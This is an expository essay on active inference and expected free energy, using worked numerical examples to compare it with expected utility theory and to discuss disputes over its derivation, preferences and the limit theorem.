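The courier has two plans. Plan a takes her down a well-lit street. It gets her to the right door with probability 0.9, and once there she can tell a right door from a wrong one with 95 per cent accuracy. Plan b takes her down an unlit street that leads to the right door for certain, but it is so dark that the door looks right or wrong with equal probability. (Whether the street is lit is also part of the state. She can see this for herself and has no preference about it, so it adds the same amount to both scores and makes no difference.)

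| | Plan a (lit) | Plan b (dark) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right door | 0.9 | 1 |
| Risk term | 0 | 0.105 |
| Ambiguity term | 0.199 | 0.693 |
| G | 0.199 | 0.799 |
| Expected log preference over states | −0.325 | −0.105 |

Plan a has a risk term of zero because it leads to the two states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which match her preference distribution. Plan b has a risk term of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 because it succeeds more often than that distribution specifies. The ambiguity term is the entropy of a 95:5 observation for plan a and of a 50:50 observation for plan b. Overall, plan a's G is lower by 0.600 nats. An agent that maximised expected log preference would instead pick plan b, because it leads to the better state more often.

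Most of the difference in G, 0.495 of the 0.600, comes from the ambiguity term. Da Costa and colleagues compare this term to the streetlight effect, in which people who lose their keys at night tend to look first under the streetlight, where they would recognise them. Light helps the searcher, who does not know where the keys are, but a better view would tell the courier on plan b nothing new, because she already knows that she will be at the right door. The ambiguity term still adds 0.693 nats to the plan's G, because it measures how noisy the observations are in each state, even when the state is certain.

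The courier also knows every probability in the problem exactly, so her preference for plan a cannot come from distrust of her model. Her choice does depend on how strongly she prefers the right door, because a stronger preference gives the state more weight relative to the observations. She switches to plan b once she prefers the right door to the wrong one by more than about 3,600 to one.

The information-gain form changes plan b's score but not plan a's. Passed through the sensor, her preferences over doors become preferences of 0.86 and 0.14 over what she sees in the light, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the dark. Plan a then has an information gain of 0.206 and an expected log preference of −0.405, so its G is still 0.199. Plan b has an information gain of zero and an expected log preference of −0.693, so its G is 0.693, which is lower than before by the remainder, 0.105.

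This is a small change, but a third plan shows that the two forms can disagree badly. Plan c leads down another dark street to the wrong door for certain. With the risk term over states, its G is 2.303 + 0.693 = 2.996, far worse than plan b's. With the information-gain form, its G is 0.693, the same as plan b's, because the right and wrong doors look alike in the dark. An agent that cares only about what it observes has no reason to prefer either plan. Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents that minimise the two forms behave differently, and in this example they do.

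### From scores to choices

An active inference agent turns its scores into a probability for each plan:

$$Q(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

This is a softmax of −G, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities that favour the highest scores. Of all probability distributions over plans, it also has the lowest free energy, defined here as average γG minus entropy, so it balances favouring good plans against keeping the distribution spread out.

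The multiplier γ is the precision, or inverse temperature. At a precision of 1, the courier chooses plan a with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.600</sup>) = 0.65. This probability rises to 0.77 at a precision of 2 and 0.95 at 5. At a precision near zero, she is about equally likely to choose either plan.

Whether she takes plan b about a third of the time depends on how she acts on these probabilities. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action and takes the action with the largest total. Under this rule, the courier always takes plan a. The rule can also lead an agent to reject the best plan. If one plan that starts by turning right has a probability of 0.4, and two that start by turning left have 0.3 each, the agent turns left. Da Costa and colleagues use this rule in simulations, but suggest using the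 probabilities themselves to model data on real behaviour.

The agent can also infer its precision. *The anatomy of choice* treats precision as an unknown quantity with its own prior, and the agent raises its estimate of precision when it expects good outcomes from the plans it is likely to follow. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes precision as confidence in the choice of plan and interprets it as the response of brain cells to dopamine, citing brain-imaging evidence.

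Low precision shrinks every difference in G by the same proportion. This makes the courier less consistent but, unlike distrust of a model, no more cautious. If only G influences the choice between two plans, the better plan remains more probable at any precision above zero. A bettor who consistently prefers betting on the coin to betting on the rain must therefore give the two bets different scores.

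Precision can change which plan is more probable when G favours one plan and something else, such as habit, favours another. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues add two quantities to G: a term that is smaller for more habitual plans, and the variational free energy of each plan, which measures how well the plan fits the observations so far. Suppose that out of habit the courier takes plan b twice as often as plan a. Habit then favours plan b by ln 2 = 0.693 nats, slightly more than the 0.600 by which G favours plan a, so the probability of plan a falls to 0.48. If precision multiplies G but not the habit term, doubling precision raises that probability to 0.62.

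An agent that scores only fixed sequences of actions can also miss good plans. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, describe a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. If each is equally likely, "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" both fail half the time. "Enter, then take whichever passage is open" always works, but it is not a fixed sequence. In *Sophisticated Inference*, the agent works out what it would believe and do next after each possible observation, then averages the resulting scores. The first step can therefore score well even when every fixed continuation scores poorly.

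### The novelty term

So far the agent has been uncertain only about states. If it is also uncertain about the parameters of its model, such as how often people carry umbrellas in a wet spell, it can choose plans that will teach it about them. The novelty term is the expected information gain about the parameters θ:

$$\text{novelty}(\pi) = E_Q\big[D_{KL}[Q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,Q(\theta)]\big]$$

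The agent subtracts the information it expects to gain about its model's parameters from G, the plan's expected free energy, so a plan from which it expects to learn more gets a better (lower) score. The subtracted term covers only parameters already in the model, so a cause that the model leaves out adds nothing to it.

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* computes novelty from the agent's tally of how often each observation has accompanied each state. Suppose the bettor's figure of 0.8 for umbrellas in a wet spell comes from eight travellers with umbrellas and two without. Observing one more traveller in a wet spell would have a novelty of 0.046 nats. If the tally were eighty and twenty, her estimate would still be 0.8, but the novelty would be only 0.005 nats. Novelty is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of evidence behind the estimate.

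Novelty is the clearest way model uncertainty enters G, and it makes the uncertain plan more attractive. If the bettor knew the 0.8 exactly, the ambiguity term for one more traveller would be 0.500 nats. Subtracting the novelty lowers this to 0.455. Someone who distrusted the 0.8 would presumably rate the plan lower, so novelty cannot explain why she might prefer the coin to the rain.

The size of the bonus depends on the version of the theory. In an earlier paper also titled *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) compute the ambiguity term from the agent's average probability, which gives the 0.455 above. In the 2026 paper, Nuijten and colleagues compute an entropy for each possible value of the parameter and average them. Their ambiguity term is already 0.455 before they subtract the novelty, so the total is 0.409. Uncertainty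 about the parameter therefore counts in the plan's favour twice. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the approach to several groups of parameters, including those for how actions change the state.

### The dispute over where G comes from

The usual argument for G is meant to extend the minimisation of variational free energy from perception to the future. If everything an organism does minimises free energy, the organism must also expect to choose plans that will minimise it, because otherwise it would be a different kind of system. It has not yet made the future observations, so it has to average over them, and proponents identify the result with G.

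Millidge and colleagues accept the outline of this argument but show that G is not what one gets by averaging free energy over future observations. The complexity term in free energy, averaged over future observations, is the expected information gain. Their "free energy of the future" therefore counts information gain as a cost, while G counts it as a benefit:

$$G = \text{free energy of the future} - \text{expected information gain}$$

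Suppose someone in a dark room is deciding whether to switch on a light. Two states are equally likely, and she likes them equally. With the light on she can tell them apart with 95 per cent accuracy, and with it off she has to guess. G is lower with the light on (0.199) than with it off (0.693), so she should switch it on. The free energy of the future is 0.693 either way. The two quantities differ by the information gain, which is her only reason to switch on the light. Millidge and colleagues conclude that G includes this term by construction.

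The free energy of the future is an upper bound on how surprising the agent expects its observations to be, relative to its preferences, so reducing it keeps that surprise low. If the agent's inference is accurate, G is a lower bound on the same surprise. An agent can therefore reduce G by increasing its information gain without making its preferred observations any more likely.

The proposed replacement is the divergence between everything the agent predicts, both observations and states, and everything it prefers. One reason given for it is that it contains the same information-gain term as G. But it also subtracts the ambiguity term from risk plus ambiguity, leaving only risk. In the light-switch example, the risk is zero whether the light is on or off, so an agent that looks one step ahead still has no reason to turn it on.

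#### Which preferences are possible

Champion and colleagues raise a different problem, which arises from assuming that the preferred observations in each state are the ones the sensor naturally gives. They consider a sensor that is right only 60 per cent of the time and an agent that wants a good reading with probability 0.8. Even if the good state were certain, the probability of a good reading would be only 0.6. To produce 0.8, the preferences over states would have to be 2 for the good state and −1 for the bad one, which are not probabilities. With this sensor, the agent's preferred probability of a good reading must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The courier's better sensor allows anything from 0.05 to 0.95, but in the dark the only possible value is 0.5.

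The restriction disappears if every observation identifies one state, but then there is no hidden state left to infer. Champion and colleagues stress that working active inference programs remain coherent, because a programmer can state the goals as preferences over states or over observations and use the version of G that fits. Problems arise when someone treats the versions as interchangeable or needs both kinds of preference at once. Champion and colleagues add that the literature contains a justification for the version with risk over states, but this version does not include the information-gain form. They find no rigorous justification, beyond intuitive appeal, for the version with risk over observations, which does include that form.

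#### Arguments from physics

The justification for the version over states comes from physics. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* starts from the requirement that the agent's final states settle into its preferred distribution. This leads to the risk term plus a non-negative multiple of the ambiguity term. If the multiple is zero, only the risk term remains, which engineers call KL control, and the courier would choose plan a with probability 0.53 instead of 0.65. A multiple of one gives G, but deriving it requires a stronger assumption about the dynamics of living systems.

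Da Costa and colleagues derive G more directly. They assume that a large organism obeys classical mechanics and so responds deterministically to its environment, and they show from this that the expected free energy of a course of action is the negative logarithm of its probability. But if the environment determines everything the agent observes, knowing the state of the environment leaves no uncertainty about the observations, and the ambiguity term is zero. The courier's 5 per cent error rate fits this derivation only if the street is described in enough detail to predict each mistake.

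Champion and colleagues discuss a similar derivation that Friston and others published in 2023 for systems without random fluctuations. Friston and his co-authors acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant in such systems. They keep it in applications so that the agent will look for situations in which its observations are clear. That may be a good reason to include the term, but it concerns how the agent should behave and does not follow from the physics.

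#### Adding priors to the model

More recent work tries to make planning a case of ordinary variational free energy minimisation. An early attempt was that of Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, who compared expected free energy with a second quantity in which the agent also has beliefs about observations it has not yet made. De Vries and colleagues took another route in 2025 by keeping the usual free energy and changing the model. They added the preference distribution and three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

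- a prior that favours plans leading to a wide spread of states,
- a prior that favours states with clear observations, and
- a prior that favours observations that are informative about the parameters.

They proved that the free energy of the enlarged model is the average G of the agent's plans plus a complexity penalty for changing its beliefs. The 2026 version of the theorem has the same structure, apart from an additive constant. If the courier's beliefs about each plan are her model's predictions, the complexity penalty is zero and she chooses by multiplying three weights.

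| Weight | Plan a (lit) | Plan b (dark) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the predicted states | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Spread of the predicted states | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Clarity of the observations | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Dividing 0.82 by the total of 1.27 gives a probability of 0.65 for plan a, the same as before. With the first weight alone, plan b would be more likely, at 0.55.

The theorem shows that an agent can plan with G by minimising a variational free energy, which answers the complaint that planning needs a separate objective. It does not explain why the agent should value information, which Millidge and colleagues had questioned, because de Vries and colleagues chose the added priors to produce G. These priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is trying to work out, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before the agent starts to reason. *Active Inference is a Subtype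 of Variational Inference* (2025) describes the result as a self-consistent optimisation problem, in which the beliefs and the priors have to fit each other.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) removes the circularity by rewriting the priors as entropy terms that the agent adds to its objective. It also finds that the epistemic priors are not enough for proper planning. When an agent treats its goal as something that has already happened, it tends to assume that chance events will go its way. If the courier updates her beliefs about plan a by multiplying each state's probability by its preference, the probability she assigns to reaching the right door rises from 0.9 to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, though her actual chance has not changed. The paper's remedy, taken from work by Lázaro-Gredilla and others, is a correction based on how uncertain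 the agent's actions are in each state. The agent maximises expected reward with this correction alone, and minimises G when the epistemic terms are added.

In three grid-world environments, an agent with both kinds of correction did better than agents with only one. Nuijten and de Vries tested a related combination in a maze where the reward was in one of two places. An agent scored 1 for reaching the right place, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. A cue revealed where the reward was, but visiting it used up a step and returned the agent to a random position. Agents without the epistemic terms did not seek out the cue. Agents whose later actions could not depend on where they ended up could not use the cue reliably. Agents that had the epistemic terms and could adapt their later actions solved the maze.

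These results support the epistemic terms for planning in environments where information is useful later. They give less support to a penalty on noisy observations when the agent already knows the state. That penalty turns the courier away from the dark street. In the analysis by Nuijten and colleagues, only the choice of entropy terms is specific to active inference, and a designer can change these terms without altering the agent's model of the world or its preferences.

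## Whether expected utility is a special case of active inference

According to the claim that expected utility is a special case of active inference, deleting the entropy terms from an agent's objective leaves expected utility. Da Costa and colleagues make a broad version of this claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They trace the idea of maximising reward back to expected utility theory and utilitarianism, and note that it also underlies game theory, optimal control and much of economics. Kuhn quotes them as writing that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory".

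### The argument for containment

The argument has four steps.

1. Represent the agent's goals by a preference distribution, and read the logarithm of each probability as a utility.
2. Score each plan by its expected free energy, G.
3. Remove everything from G that does not come from the preferences.
4. What remains is minus the expected log preference, so an agent that minimises it maximises expected utility.

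Sajid and colleagues carry out the third step in two ways. One starts from the information-gain form of G and drops the information gain, which leaves the expected log preference over observations. The other starts from risk plus ambiguity. Splitting the risk term in two gives

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E_Q[\ln \tilde P(s)]}_{\text{expected log preference}} - \underbrace{H[Q(s\mid\pi)]}_{\text{entropy of predicted states}} + \underbrace{E_Q\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity term}}$$

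and dropping the last two terms leaves the expected log preference over states.

The algebra is correct, but "removing uncertainty" can mean changing the agent's situation or changing the agent. If every plan led with certainty to a state the agent could observe perfectly, both terms would be zero. But there would be no probabilities left to weigh, and under any sensible theory, the agent should pick the best outcome. The bettor with the fair coin knows the odds exactly, yet the entropy of her bet is still 0.693 nats. Removing that entropy without changing the bet requires deleting it from the formula, which makes her a different agent.

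G also agrees with expected utility under less drastic conditions. If neither the entropy nor the ambiguity varies between plans, they cannot affect the ranking. Sajid and colleagues' equation for their second reduction requires only that the two terms cancel. They would cancel for a fair coin that lands in a room so dark that heads and tails look alike, because both would be 0.693. G would then equal minus the expected log preference, even though the agent would be as uncertain as it could be.

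Sajid and colleagues expect the two reductions to produce comparable behaviour, but for the courier they produce expected utility maximisers that make opposite choices. One takes the dark street, where her expected log preference over states is higher, and the other takes the lit street, where her expected log preference over observations is higher. The conflict disappears if every observation identifies the state. The information gain then equals the entropy of the predicted states, so both reductions delete the same quantity. This is the bettor's situation, since watching the coin land tells her everything she did not know about it.

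### The limit result

There is a way to reach expected utility without deleting anything. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, keep G whole and make the preferences stronger. They give each state s a reward R(s) and set its preference probability proportional to e<sup>βR(s)</sup>. The number β is an inverse temperature: at zero the agent likes all states equally, and as β grows its preferences sharpen. When the agent can observe the state,

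$$G(\pi) = -\beta\,E_Q[R(s)] - H[Q(s\mid\pi)] + \text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every plan. The first term grows in proportion to β. The entropy does not, and it can never exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. If two plans differ in expected reward, the difference will therefore outweigh the entropy once β is large enough. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β goes to infinity, a sequence of actions that minimises G also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes one with the highest entropy. The result also holds with hidden states, except that entropy minus ambiguity then breaks the ties.

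This is why the courier switches to the dark street once her preference for the right door passes about 3,600 to one. In other problems much weaker preferences are enough. In the 2013 waiting game of Friston and colleagues, an agent must decide how long to hold out for a high offer. They simulated the game with and without the entropy term, setting the utility of the high offer at 4 and raising that of the low offer from 0 to 8. The probabilities of accepting were almost the same in both versions, but the entropy term made the agent wait slightly longer, most noticeably when the two offers were equally good.

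Da Costa and colleagues' explanation of the limit is misleading in one respect. They point out that the preference distribution ends up entirely on the states with the highest reward, and they describe the agent as choosing the plan most likely to reach those states. That rule is not expected utility maximisation. Under it, someone who prefers a certain dinner to a 5 per cent chance of a holiday would have to take the chance, because only the chance can lead to the holiday, which has the highest reward. The theorem avoids this mistake because β goes to infinity only after the best plan has been found for each value of β. For every β above a certain value, the best plan is the dinner. At infinity itself, the preference distribution no longer ranks a dinner above nothing. The expected utility maximiser is therefore the limit of a series of active inference agents, none of which has exactly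 her preferences.

The result also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Da Costa and colleagues judge plans by Bellman optimality. An agent meets this standard if, from every state and at every time, its choices maximise the total reward it can expect from then on. Backward induction finds such choices by working out the last decision for every situation that might arise, then the decision before it, and so on back to the present.

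The standard active inference agent, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is Bellman optimal only when it plans a single step. On the short route with one blocked passage, every fixed sequence succeeds half the time. If a longer road succeeds seven times in ten, a standard agent with strong preferences takes the longer road, while the recursive agent of *Sophisticated Inference* takes the short route. With strong enough preferences, the recursive agent is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. The standard agent's mistake comes from committing to a sequence in advance, not from how it weighs probability against utility. An expected utility maximiser who had to commit in the same way would also take the longer road.

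The theorem also requires the agent to infer hidden states exactly, which Da Costa and colleagues say the published recursive scheme does not generally do. The agent must also know the reward function and the probability of every state transition. The theorem therefore applies only to agents with no uncertainty about their models, and the strength of their preferences brings these agents into line with expected utility. It does not support the idea that an active inference agent becomes an expected utility maximiser when its model uncertainty goes away.

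### The unit of utility

The theorem has to specify β because rescaling an agent's utilities changes its preference distribution. Utilities of 0, 1 and 10 for nothing, the dinner and the holiday give the holiday a preference probability of 0.9998. Dividing all three utilities by ten lowers that probability to 0.56, with 0.23 for the dinner and 0.21 for nothing.

The difference can change which option is chosen. The table compares the certain dinner with a ticket that has a 5 per cent chance of the holiday. Each value is the expected utility plus the entropy, omitting a constant shared by both options.

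| Utility of the holiday | Utility of the dinner | Value of the certain dinner | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.249 |

An expected utility maximiser chooses the dinner in every row. The active inference agent chooses the dinner in the top row, is almost indifferent in the middle row, and chooses the ticket in the bottom row.

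A large unit does not remove every disagreement. If the utilities are those in the top row and the chance of the holiday rises to 9 per cent, the dinner still has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.9, but the ticket's entropy of 0.303 brings its value to 1.203. A larger unit would reverse this choice too, but for any finite unit there are lotteries so close in expected utility that entropy determines the choice between them.

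To translate an expected utility maximiser into an active inference agent, a modeller therefore has to supply a unit that expected utility theory does not contain. The precision γ cannot serve as that unit, because it multiplies the whole of G and so scales entropy and utility equally. Friston and colleagues say that the balance between exploring and exploiting depends on the relative utilities of the outcomes, not on γ.

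Friston regards the fixed unit as an advantage. Preferences and information are both measured in nats, so an agent can weigh one against the other. Expected utility theory provides no general rate for that exchange. Active inference is therefore the more specific theory, because it predicts how much expected utility an agent will give up for a nat of entropy or information. Experiments could show that people do not trade at that rate.

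The translation can also break down completely if the prizes have no upper limit. Kuhn describes the St Petersburg game, in which the prize starts at two dollars and doubles with each toss of heads until the first tails. The average prize is infinite, but with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function the game's expected utility is 2 ln 2, the utility of four dollars. To build a preference distribution from this function, a modeller would take the exponential of each prize's utility, which is just the prize itself (2, 4, 8 and so on). The sum of these numbers is infinite, so they cannot be scaled into probabilities. The modeller could cap the prizes, or first weight them by some other distribution, but the log preference would then no longer be the gambler's utility plus a constant.

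### Curved utilities and the paraglider

Kuhn illustrates his complaint about linear utility with a paraglider choosing which of two mountains to climb. One is 1 kilometre high, and she reaches the top with probability 0.6. The other is 1.5 kilometres high, and she reaches the top with probability 0.4. If she fails, she ends up in the chasm between them, at height zero.

| | Lower mountain | Higher mountain |
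|---|---|---|
| Expected height | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 |
| Entropy | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| G, with utility equal to height | −1.273 | −1.273 |
| G, with utility equal to the square root of height | −1.273 | −1.163 |
| G, with utility equal to the square of height | −1.273 | −1.573 |

The values of G leave out a constant that depends on the utility function, so they can be negative. When utility equals height, the constant is 2.104 and both climbs have a full G of 0.831.

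If utility equals height, the active inference agent is indifferent between the mountains. Kuhn contrasts this agent with an expected utility maximiser with a curved utility function. If her utility is the square root of height, she is risk averse and climbs the lower mountain, and if it is the square of height, she climbs the higher one. He concludes that expected utility may do better here at producing the caution that proponents of active inference want.

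But the example compares two utility functions, not two theories. The climbs have the same entropy, so G ranks them by expected utility alone, and an expected utility maximiser whose utility equalled height would also be indifferent between them. When the curved utility goes into the preference distribution, the active inference agent makes the same choices as the expected utility maximiser, as the last two rows of the table show.

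Kuhn anticipates this reply. He accepts that the preferences match if active inference allows each agent its own utility function, but he doubts that this is compatible with the "physicalist/nonsubjectivist philosophy" behind the theory. In practice, modellers have allowed such functions for years. In the waiting game, Friston and colleagues normally assigned a utility of 4 to accepting the high offer, 2 to accepting the low one and 1 to every other result, and converted these into preferences. They did not derive the numbers from a physical quantity, and could just as well have used the square root of an amount of money.

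The limit theorem also doesn't assume that utility is linear in money or height. Its R can be any finite number assigned to a state, and Da Costa and colleagues describe reward as scoring the utility of each state. They do assume that rewards add up over time, which matters when utility is curved. If an agent with square-root utility receives 10 dollars on each of two days, adding the daily utilities gives 6.32, but the utility of the 20-dollar total is 4.47. A modeller who wants the utility of the total can include the running total in the state and give the whole reward at the end. Da Costa and colleagues similarly enlarge the state to handle rewards that depend on the previous action.

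The scale of utility is a harder problem than its shape for the claim that expected utility is a special case of active inference. Kuhn writes that optimal behaviour is the same in both accounts only if utility is a positive affine transformation of reward, meaning reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Even then the accounts can disagree, because multiplying the utilities can change the choice between the dinner and the ticket, though adding a constant does not.

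### A bridge through bounded rationality

Having argued against simple containment, Kuhn looks for a more formal connection in information-theoretic bounded rationality, the framework that Ortega, Braun and colleagues developed for agents with limited resources. Such an agent maximises expected utility minus a charge for processing information:

$$F(Q) = \underbrace{E_Q[U(s)]}_{\text{expected utility}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid a)\,\|\,P(s\mid a)\big]}_{\text{information cost}}$$

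In Kuhn's version, P(s|a) is the distribution over states that action a leads to, and Q(s|a) is the distribution the agent arrives at after a limited amount of deliberation. The further Q moves from P, the more the agent pays, and a high β makes information cheap. The Q that maximises F is

$$Q^*(s\mid a) = \frac{P(s\mid a)\,e^{\beta U(s)}}{Z(a)}$$

where Z(a) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one.

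Kuhn then uses Q* as the agent's preference distribution. He assumes, as active inference does, that preferences over states do not depend on the action that leads to them. Substituting Q* back into F gives the negative KL divergence between predicted and preferred states, plus a term he treats as constant. If the agent can observe the state, minimising this divergence is the same as minimising G. He concludes that the boundedly rational agent and the active inference agent behave identically under full observation.

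The assumption about preferences fails for the paraglider because the two mountains have different Q* distributions. With β = 1, the Q* for the lower mountain gives its summit a probability of 0.80, the chasm 0.20 and the higher summit zero. The Q* for the higher mountain gives its summit 0.75, the chasm 0.25 and the lower summit zero. If she used either distribution to judge both climbs, the other climb would have an infinite divergence, because it might take her to a summit to which that distribution gives zero probability.

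The supposed constant, ln Z(a), also varies, from 0.709 for the lower mountain to 0.872 for the higher one. These are the largest values of F the paraglider can achieve with each climb, so a bounded agent who maximises F climbs the higher mountain, while the active inference agent is indifferent. Both values exceed the expected utility of 0.6, as if she could improve her odds by accepting a penalty. A negative β would make her cautious instead.

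The link between the two theories does hold if the information cost uses the same starting distribution P for every action. Suppose P gives every state an equal probability, whatever the agent does, and Q is what the agent predicts for each action. Then Z no longer depends on the action, and the preference distribution is proportional to e<sup>βU(s)</sup>, the form Kuhn uses when he compares the two theories' preferences. Maximising F is now the same as minimising G. But the information cost now measures how far an action's predicted outcomes are from an even spread over all the states, and no longer measures deliberation. An action with a perfectly predictable result therefore has the highest information cost, even if predicting it takes no thought.

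For hidden states, Kuhn applies the information cost to states and observations together. The result is the divergence that Millidge and colleagues proposed as a replacement for G, and it lacks G's ambiguity term. In the information-gain form that Kuhn uses, subtracting the ambiguity brings the courier's score to zero on both streets, so the bounded agent is indifferent between them.

Kuhn considers it unsettled whether expected utility is a special case of active inference. He accepts that active inference can subsume an agent that simply maximises reward, and he says that expected utility cannot compete with the first principles behind active inference. But he adds that the debate over which objective follows from those principles is still open.

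### The complete class theorem

Another argument would make active inference broad enough to cover almost any behaviour. It rests on the complete class theorem, a statistical result that goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Henriksen (2020), in *Variational Free Energy and Economics*, takes the theorem to mean that for any pair of loss functions and decisions, some prior makes the decisions optimal. Friston gives a similar account and infers that Bayesian mechanics, his term for the mathematics of belief-guided behaviour, can only describe a person's choices as rational given that person's priors, not prescribe rational choice.

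Roughly, the theorem covers only admissible decisions, those for which no alternative is at least as good in every state and better in some. Suppose carrying an umbrella gives a walker 1 unit of trouble whether or not it rains, while going without gives her 3 units if it rains and none if it stays dry. Carrying it is optimal if she thinks the chance of rain is at least a third, and leaving it at home is optimal if she thinks the chance is at most a third, so each choice is optimal under some prior. But a heavier umbrella that gives her 2 units of trouble in either weather isn't optimal under any prior, because the light one is always less trouble.

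An observer can still make the heavy umbrella optimal by changing the assumed losses, for instance by supposing that the walker enjoys the exercise. Henriksen allows this by treating priors and loss functions as the same thing, so that prior preferences serve as subjective utility. The article acknowledges that this makes many statements derived from the theorem unfalsifiable.

Even in its correct form, the theorem gives no reason to prefer active inference to expected utility. It defines an optimal decision as one that minimises expected cost, which is the same as maximising expected utility, with no bonus for entropy or penalty for ambiguity. If the courier cares only about reaching the right door, the theorem does not apply to her choice of the lit street, because the dark street is more likely to get her there.

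The theorem also does not imply that a theory with free priors prescribes nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allow any utilities, and Savage allows almost any priors, but their theories still require consistency. An agent who makes the usual Allais choices must therefore revise one of those choices or reject an axiom. Active inference likewise rules out many choices once a modeller has fixed the preference distribution and the generative model.

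Some proponents treat active inference as prescriptive. Sajid and colleagues call the behaviour of expected utility maximisers in their simulations sub-optimal, and they hold that Bayes optimality comes from optimising expected free energy instead. This is difficult to reconcile with Friston's descriptive reading, on which an expected utility maximiser has different priors but makes no mistake. If the theory is only descriptive, the fact that expected utility is a special case of it gives no grounds for correcting an economist's account of rational choice. To defend it as prescriptive, proponents need an argument that a rational agent should care about entropy and ambiguity, which the reductions do not provide.

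### What a special case is worth

Sajid and colleagues describe active inference as Bayesian decision theory plus optimal Bayesian design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment. Removing the information gain leaves Bayesian decision theory, and removing the preferences leaves optimal Bayesian design. Any theory that adds something to expected utility contains expected utility in this sense, even if the addition is arbitrary, such as a bonus for options early in the alphabet.

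Active inference can also be a special case of a utility-based framework. Friston and colleagues note that Ortega and Braun's framework yields the 2013 scheme when the utility function is the log probability of outcomes and their causes under a generative model.

The limit result is more informative because it leaves the theory intact and gives conditions under which its choices agree with expected utility. Newtonian mechanics is similarly a limiting case of relativity, but physicists accepted relativity because its predictions were right where the two theories differ, not because it contains Newton's laws. Active inference and expected utility differ when preferences are moderate and plans vary in entropy or ambiguity. If people chose as G predicts in those cases, economists who use expected utility to measure welfare would have reason to worry.

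Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, says in an essay on theories of agency that active inference includes expected utility maximisation as a special case if one reads log probabilities as utilities and sets aside the value of information. But he thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals. Economists have well-developed theories of how expected utility maximisers compete and bargain with one another. Ngo, who calls his understanding of active inference incomplete, knows of no comparable account of how goals compete and bargain within a single active inference agent.

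He thinks this matters because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal. He wants a theory that applies equally well to parts of a mind, whole people, and companies or countries. In his view, active inference treats the parts of an agent as cooperating and allows strategic behaviour only between agents.

Ngo also objects to the usual way of combining expected utility maximisers into a group, which is to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. If Alice's utility has the larger weight, she gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake scores the same. An expected utility maximiser cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, even if the toss seems fairer. An active inference agent can, because its entropy bonus rewards unpredictability, regardless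 of fairness. Ngo instead suggests modelling an agent as a coalition whose members make predictions through markets, choose actions by auction and settle their values by voting.

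## Why active inference is not linear in probability, even with a known model

In active inference, the risk term is the negative expected log preference minus the entropy of the predicted states. The entropy, which lets an agent prefer a coin toss to getting either result for certain, also makes risk nonlinear in probability, even when the agent knows every probability exactly.

Expected log preference is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it is linear in probability. With a fixed sensor the ambiguity term is linear too, because it averages a fixed amount of noise for each state. Entropy is not linear. Write V for minus the risk term, and let m be the mixture that plays lottery p with probability a and lottery q otherwise. Then

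$$V(m) = \underbrace{a\,V(p) + (1-a)\,V(q)}_{\text{average of the two values}} + \underbrace{a\,D_{KL}[p\,\|\,m] + (1-a)\,D_{KL}[q\,\|\,m]}_{\text{bonus for mixing}}$$

Under expected utility theory, the mixture would be worth exactly the average. The bonus is positive whenever p and q differ, and it equals the average information that the outcome carries about which lottery produced it.

### The 80:20 example

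Suppose an airline passenger's preference distribution assigns probability 0.8 to a window seat and 0.2 to an aisle seat. At check-in, she can choose the window seat or a random draw between the two with known odds. She will see which seat she gets, so the ambiguity term is zero and only the risk term matters.

| Lottery | Expected log preference | Entropy | Risk term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window for certain | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
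| 80:20 draw | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| Aisle for certain | −1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |

The passenger prefers a draw with an 80% chance of the window and a 20% chance of the aisle to either seat for certain. An agent that maximised expected log preference would take the guaranteed window, which scores −0.223 against −0.500 for the draw. The passenger is also exactly indifferent between a guaranteed window and a coin toss between the two seats, although she likes the window better.

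This violates the independence axiom. She prefers the window to the aisle, so the axiom requires her to keep that preference when each is mixed with an 80 per cent chance of the window. The mixtures are the window for certain and an 80:20 draw between the window and the aisle, and she prefers the draw. She also violates the weaker principle that a higher chance of the better prize is better, which most theories without the independence axiom still include.

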